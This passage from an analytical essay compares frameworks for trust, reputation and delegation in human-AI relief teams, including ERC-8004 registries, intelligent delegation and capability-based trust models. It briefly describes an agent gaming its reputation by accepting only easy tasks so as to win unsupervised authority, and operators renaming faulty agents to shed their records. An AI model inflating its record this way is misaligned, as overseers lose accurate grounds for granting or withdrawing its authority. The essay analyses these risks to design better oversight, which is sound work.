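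The model has not yet been fitted to data from real markets, so its percentages are illustrative. It also describes someone who weighs future profits, whereas the relief team's planning agent earns nothing for itself. If the agent sends a parcel into the river because its map is wrong, a deposit will improve later deliveries only if it makes the operator fix the map.

### Registries for AI agents

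Several proposals would give AI agents records that other people's systems can read. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, has three registries. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, the identity registry gives each agent a permanent token with a description of what it can do and the address that controls it. The reputation registry lets clients attach feedback, but doesn't specify how to combine that feedback into a score. The validation registry holds other evidence, such as cryptographic proofs about an agent's work.

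The token makes a name permanent but does not tie it to a legally responsible operator, so the operator can abandon the name and register another. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity without an economic identity. The token helps an honest agent carry its record between markets, but it can't stop whitewashing by itself.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes running agents on secure hardware that can prove their code matches a particular fingerprint, which could help with updates. A record attached to the fingerprint would not carry over unnoticed to a different program. However, correcting a spelling mistake changes the fingerprint, just as switching to a new model does, so a team would still have to decide how much of the old record to keep. If the planning agent uses a language model on another company's computers, a fingerprint of the agent's own code would not reveal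 a change in that model.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) focuses on what a record should contain. Its design keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work and gives more weight to results from stricter checks. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus ten security audits checked only by automatic scanners. A second agent has completed 50 debugging tasks, but experts have reviewed 30 of its security audits and found 85% successful. For a security audit of software handling $10 million, the system would rank the second agent higher and could reject the first or require a larger deposit from it.

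This is a sensible way to choose between the two, but *AgentReputation* is a conceptual design without experiments. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to measure the strictness of a check and how newcomers should earn their first card. Each entry on a card would record the agent, the task, the type and strictness of the check, the result, the time and any later dispute, but not the agent's version, so the 30 expert-reviewed audits could belong to a model the operator has since replaced.

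### What people have to lose

Each labeller in the relief team has one legally recognised identity and can't exchange it for another. Xu contrasts people with software agents, which nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine. People can also own property, sign contracts and be held responsible for breaking them, so reputation is only one of several reasons for them to behave well.

A bad record harms a human labeller much more than a supplier. A supplier with a hundred agents can withdraw one and keep selling the rest, while a labeller whom relief agencies consider careless may lose their livelihood. The labeller can also improve with training or rest, and the old record then harms them even though it is no longer accurate.

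Xu mentions bankruptcy protection, a legal way for people to start again by escaping debts they cannot pay. A reputation system could similarly delete a labeller's old errors after a fixed time. The team would lose some information, but much less than if it let an operator rename a faulty planning agent, because the labeller would still be the same person and could not use the fresh start again the next day. Friedman and Resnick's one-per-person identifiers would also protect people, because each person would have a different identifier in each community, so a bad week on a flood mission would not count against them in unrelated work.

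A team that ignores these differences may penalize people for a problem that software creates. If it distrusts every newcomer because suppliers can rename their agents, a new human labeller will also have to earn its trust, perhaps by working unpaid or accepting the worst shifts. The team could remove that reason for suspicion by checking once that the labeller is a real person who has not worked there under another name, but it would still need to test how well the newcomer labels rooftops.

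## How far do frameworks built for mixed teams go?

The relief team has to decide who gets each task, how closely to check the result and what to change after an error, and its people and machines make these decisions about each other. Most of the models so far handle only one of these decisions, and only one direction of trust. Four proposals from work on AI agents, rescue robots, the psychology of teams and automated cars attempt more, but trust doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

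### Authority that grows with the record

Delegating a task means handing over some authority with the work, and someone still has to answer for the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose rules for delegating tasks from person to machine, machine to machine and machine to person.

They treat reputation as a public, verifiable history of reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets for a particular task. A planning agent with a good record might clear the coordinator's threshold for dropping blankets but not for dropping insulin. Elsewhere they define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that a member can do the task within its stated limits and unstated purpose. The threshold and the degree of belief are different quantities, and the team needs both. For example, the coordinator may believe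 that the agent succeeds 92% of the time but require 95% for insulin.

Members then gain authority as their record improves. A member that has earned little trust works under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a high reputation works with little interference. If a member's reputation drops suddenly, the system immediately withdraws its permissions, including those it has passed down a chain of delegation. In high-stakes work, even a member with a good record gets access only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person has approved it.

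Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways to keep the record, including a tamper-proof ledger of every outcome. They warn that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose two planning agents each succeed at 99% of easy deliveries and 70% of hard ones. One accepts 100 easy deliveries and ends with a beta score of about 0.98, while the other accepts 50 of each kind and ends with about 0.84. If the score determines how much authority an agent gets, the agent that accepted only easy deliveries will be the one allowed to make hard ones without supervision.

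One proposed remedy is a portfolio of signed credentials, one for each skill, instead of a single score. An agent could then no longer use its record of road deliveries as evidence that it can deliver in floods, but it could still build its flood record by picking the easiest floods. A team can prevent that by choosing the agent's tasks itself.

Work is often delegated more than once. If the coordinator delegates to the planning agent and the agent delegates to the classifier, the agent must check the classifier's work and pass on signed evidence that it did so. The coordinator holds the agent responsible for everything, and the agent seeks redress from the classifier. At certain points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. In practice, an operator would have to bear that liability.

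The proposal also covers how delegation affects people. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame. A coordinator who approves forty proposals an hour could easily end up in that position. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they suggest giving people some tasks just to maintain their skills.

### Enough trust for the next task

Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, want people and robots to judge each other by the same three standards. Each member estimates every teammate's capability (whether it is right for the task), predictability (whether its actions fit the team's goals and the situation) and integrity (whether it acts to support the team and its principles). The relevant estimates must together reach a threshold before the mission can proceed effectively. *Incorporating a 'ladder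 of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, a related paper from 2024, describes trust as adapting to the team's performance, so a member can move up or down the ladder during a mission.

In this scheme, integrity is a property of individual actions rather than of someone's character. Suppose a robot saves its battery by not scanning a room for hazards. In an empty building the choice harms nobody, but it counts against the robot if a teammate is about to walk in. A history of such choices becomes the robot's reputation. This is fairer to people than a fixed judgement of their honesty, but an observer still has to work out why somebody acted, because a robot that skipped the scan to save power looks the same as one that failed to notice the room.

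Hunt and colleagues' working hypothesis is that trust in the whole system is limited by its weakest component. When any error ruins the result, the weakest component's reliability is a safe upper limit, but the whole system's reliability can be much lower. In the earlier example of a drone, a classifier and a planning agent, the weakest of the three is right 80% of the time, but only 68% of deliveries succeed. If the team needed 75% of deliveries to succeed, judging it by its weakest member would wrongly suggest that it was reliable enough. When members check each other, the hypothesis can set the limit too low, because a careful labeller may correct most of a poor classifier's mistakes.

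They also doubt that anyone can program a robot with social values. Robots can share the team's goals and obey legal principles, but people must decide what to do when those principles don't settle the matter, such as whether to risk one life to defuse a bomb that threatens many.

Webb and Hunt extended the idea in 2026 into a cycle that runs before, during and after a mission. Beforehand, the team surveys its members' trust, explains how the robots make decisions and writes down when control should pass from a robot to a person. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people override a robot, how close they stand to it and who is talking to whom. Each robot keeps two models:

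- The "trust-out" model estimates how far the robot can trust each teammate. If a teammate breaks a regulation, the robot may watch that teammate more closely.
- The "trust-in" model estimates how far each teammate trusts the robot. If people start taking over its controls, the robot may try to repair their trust.

If trust still falls short, a person takes more control of the robot. Afterwards, the team simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently.

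The live measurements are the least certain part. In the earlier experiment in which two robots stopped responding, the researchers tracked the movements of 22 people and their robots in a space of about 200 square metres. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. This is a first result for one of many possible signs of trust, and the experiment did not test the whole cycle. Other signs are ambiguous, such as how long people look at something, which according to Webb and Hunt may increase when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain.

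The software could also count the same evidence more than once. Webb and Hunt suggest that if A trusts B and B trusts C, a network calculation could estimate A's trust in C and add the result to A's model as evidence. Suppose the coordinator trusts the classifier because a labeller does, and the labeller trusts it because the coordinator keeps approving the classifier's labels. Each round of the calculation could then raise the estimates of both people's trust in the classifier, even though nobody has checked any more images.

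### Following trust through repeated work

McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, consider only people's trust in AI, but they follow it over many rounds of work. Their framework adapts a standard description of human teams and has three parts:

- Inputs are the characteristics of the person, the machine and the setting.
- Processes are what the team does together, such as planning, coordinating and watching for each other's errors. These shape trust, and trust shapes them in turn.
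- Outputs are results such as reliance and performance.

One round is called a "performance episode", and its outputs become inputs to the next. In the researchers' example, an AI system monitoring a radio telescope finds a reading it cannot identify and alerts a person, who acts on the alert or gives the system feedback. For the relief team, an episode might start when an image arrives and end with news of where the parcel landed.

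In the cycle, the same feature can matter at one stage and not at another. Explanations may be critical while a labeller is getting to know the classifier and less useful a month later. Close monitoring may also become less necessary, though the team would have to resume it after an update.

McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found more than 470 factors that might affect trust in AI. They argue that researchers should choose the relevant factors for each kind of team by studying its goals, tasks, users and risks. Obi and colleagues also concluded from their simulations that no single trust model suits every project. But CHAI-T makes no numerical prediction until someone chooses the factors, so an experiment can support or refute a particular choice but hardly the framework itself. McGrath and colleagues leave validation to future work and caution that processes from human teams may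 not carry over to teams with machines.

Like Lee and See, they want trust to be well calibrated, not as high as possible.

### One scale for people and machines

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is the most precise of the four proposals. It describes every trustee, human or machine, by a set of capabilities, each with a value from 0 to 1. These can include honesty or benevolence as well as skills, and every task requires a certain level of each.

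The trustor does not know the trustee's true level, so it keeps a range of possible values, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. At first the range runs from 0 to 1. If the trustee succeeds at a task whose requirement lies within the range, l rises to that requirement. If the trustee fails, u falls to it. When a machine is the trustor, its trust for a task that requires level r is:

- 1, if r is at or below l
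- (u − r) / (u − l), if r is between l and u
- 0, if r is at or above u

When a task requires several capabilities, the machine multiplies the results. For example, an image of a half-submerged street might require a level of 0.6 in reading unclear pictures and 0.3 in local knowledge.

| Trustee | Reading unclear pictures | Local knowledge | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Range 0.4–0.8, so 0.50 | Range 0.2–0.6, so 0.75 | 0.38 |
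| Classifier | Range 0.5–0.9, so 0.75 | Range 0–0.4, so 0.25 | 0.19 |

This lets the planning agent compare a person and a program directly, even on a kind of image that neither has seen. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) adds a rule for turning trust into reliance, which assigns each task to the member with the highest expected reward after costs. If a correct label is worth 100 points, the labeller's time costs 25 and the classifier's costs 1, the expected gain is 12.5 points from the labeller and 17.8 from the classifier. The classifier gets the job, although it is trusted less, because its cost is so much lower. This example has no penalty for a wrong label, and a large enough one would reverse the choice.

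The simple updating rule ignores the length of the record. A hundred successes at level 0.4 produce the same lower limit as one, and a single failure on an image of level 0.2 reduces that limit to 0.2 in both cases. The rule also counts a failure against every capability the task required. If a new labeller fails on an image that requires 0.3 in reading pictures and 0.9 in local knowledge, the rule lowers both upper limits to those values. The labeller then appears to be bad at reading pictures, though the more likely problem is that they don't know the district. For robots, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues offer an alternative that fits the ranges to the share of successes at each level over the whole history. This should reduce both problems if there are enough results.

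The version of the model for people's trust replaces the sharp limits with smooth curves, and it was tested online with 284 people. Participants rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks required, watched videos of a simulated car attempting three of them, and rated their trust in the car to do the fourth. The model's predictions had an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for Soh and colleagues' model, which judges the similarity of tasks from their descriptions, and 0.280 for a model similar to OPTIMo. The new model had an advantage, though, because it used people's own ratings of what each task required. Its average error was also larger than one step on the seven-point scale that participants used.

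The researchers tested a robot's trust in others only in simulation, with invented trustees whose abilities never changed.

### The four proposals compared

The satisficing column includes Webb and Hunt's extension, and the last column includes Ali and colleagues' method of sharing out tasks.

| | Intelligent delegation | Satisficing trust | CHAI-T | Two-way capability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
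| Directions of trust | Person to machine, machine to machine, machine to person | Any pair, and the whole team | Person to machine | Person to machine and machine to person |
| Causes of errors | Logs and audits, but no rule for dividing blame | Separates capability from integrity; reviews decisions after the mission | Members watch for errors; no method for tracing them | None; a failure can count against every capability the task required |
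| Ability at each task | Credentials for particular skills | Capability judged for the task and situation | A separate model for each application | Capabilities compared with the task's requirements |
| Uncertainty | No formula | Probabilities | Left to each application | A range for each capability |
| Correlated errors | Warns against relying on a few models, but does not adjust scores | No adjustment | Not covered | Not covered |
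| Changing identity | Lasting identifiers, and proof that the code is unmodified | Reputation mainly covers one mission | Not covered | Not covered |
| Link to reliance | More trust brings more authority and less oversight | A threshold for proceeding, and more human control below it | Trust affects reliance, with no fixed rule | Highest expected reward gets the task |
| Tests with people | None | 22 people, for one sign of trust | None | 284 people, for trust in a car only |

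None of the four proposals in this table has a tested account of how one person's opinion of a machine changes another's. TIP, the model of how trust spreads between teammates, would fill that gap. Combining the proposals would be hard, because a credential, a threshold and a capability range are different kinds of quantity, and the combination would still not correct for correlated errors.

### Tracing the lost parcel

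Suppose a drone photographs brown water, the classifier labels it "dry", a tired labeller confirms the label, and the planning agent sends a parcel there.

Under the rules for intelligent delegation, the record would show who produced the label, who checked it and who relied on it. If the planning agent had used yesterday's labels, the dates in the record would be enough to identify the mistake. In this case, however, every signature is genuine and every required check took place. The coordinator can hold the planning agent responsible, and the agent can seek redress from the two members that supplied the label. But the record isn't enough to divide the blame between those two, because it doesn't show whether the labeller judged the image independently. If the word "dry" was already on the screen, the second signature adds little evidence to the first, and a system that counts signatures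 will overrate the next label too.

The two-way capability model assumes that one member carries out each task alone. The team must therefore divide the delivery into photographing, labelling, checking and planning, and decide which of these failed, before the model can learn anything. The team must also supply the level of capability that the image required, and the classifier's case goes wrong at this step. Suppose the classifier's range for reading pictures is 0.5 to 0.9. If somebody records the image as an ordinary field that requires 0.2, the lower limit falls to 0.2, and trust in the classifier for an image that requires 0.4 drops from 1 to 0.71. Recording it instead as a hard image that requires 0.8 lowers the upper limit to 0.8 and leaves that trust at 1.

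The team could record the right level only if it already knew that brown water confuses the classifier, which is what it hoped to learn from the failure. The model also doesn't represent the labeller's tiredness, unless somebody treats alertness as another capability and updates it during the shift.

### Checking the work instead of scoring the worker

A sceptic could argue that the team should spend less effort on estimating trust and more on making it unnecessary. If a program can test whether a drop point lies on mapped high ground, the planning agent's reputation hardly matters for that question. Tomašev and colleagues accept much of this argument. They propose splitting a task until somebody can verify each piece, and they call delegation "trustless" when verification is easy enough.

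Interdependence analysis, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed as part of a design method called Coactive Design, also starts from the work. For each step of a task, designers ask who could do it, who could help, and what the members need from each other. Members need to be able to see what their teammates are doing, predict what they will do next and redirect them. For the relief team, designers might find that the coordinator cannot see how old the labels behind a proposal are. Printing the labels' date beside each proposal would prevent some lost parcels, regardless of anyone's trust score.

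The method also distinguishes tasks by how much the members depend on each other. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, describe a hierarchy that runs from complete independence, through complementary independence and optional interdependence, to required interdependence, in which neither member can do the task competently alone. A labeller who can read most images without the classifier can ignore it when in doubt. But if neither can interpret a cloudy image alone, the labeller has to rely on the classifier however low its score, and the team would gain more from improving how they work together than from refining the score.

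Clear roles and good displays take little effort to set up, and a team should probably put them in place before it builds a trust model. But they don't establish who is good at a role, and much of the work takes a lot of time or effort to verify. If a labeller needs three minutes to check an image properly, 400 images take 20 hours. Somebody may have to travel to a remote field to verify that it is dry, and that person could have delivered the parcel on the same trip. There may be no way to test whether one village needs food more than another, and splitting the question into parts that a program can test could leave out the part that matters.

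Some forms of verification also bring back the problems of scoring. Tomašev and colleagues list the option of having several agents judge a result and rewarding those that agree with the majority. If the majority are models that share an error, a labeller who notices it and disagrees loses the reward, and would soon learn to agree with them.

A team that can't check everything still needs a rough estimate of reliability to decide which checks are worth making. The estimate matters most for tasks that are hard to verify and hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system reassign a failed task automatically if the effects are reversible, and require it to stop or call a person if the effects are serious and irreversible. Under this rule, a system could reassign the task after mislabeling a stored image, but a parcel dropped in the river would require it to stop or call a person. Because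 the drop can't be undone, the last useful time to check is just before it.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* extends Johnson and colleagues' analysis of who could do each step, and with whose help, to include each member's competence and willingness, as well as external factors. A skilled labeller who is unwilling to work another night shift would then count as unavailable for a step the original analysis might have assigned to them. The researchers evaluated the framework through expert interviews and a focus group on a search-and-rescue scenario. These methods can show whether designers find it useful, but not whether teams designed with it make fewer mistakes.
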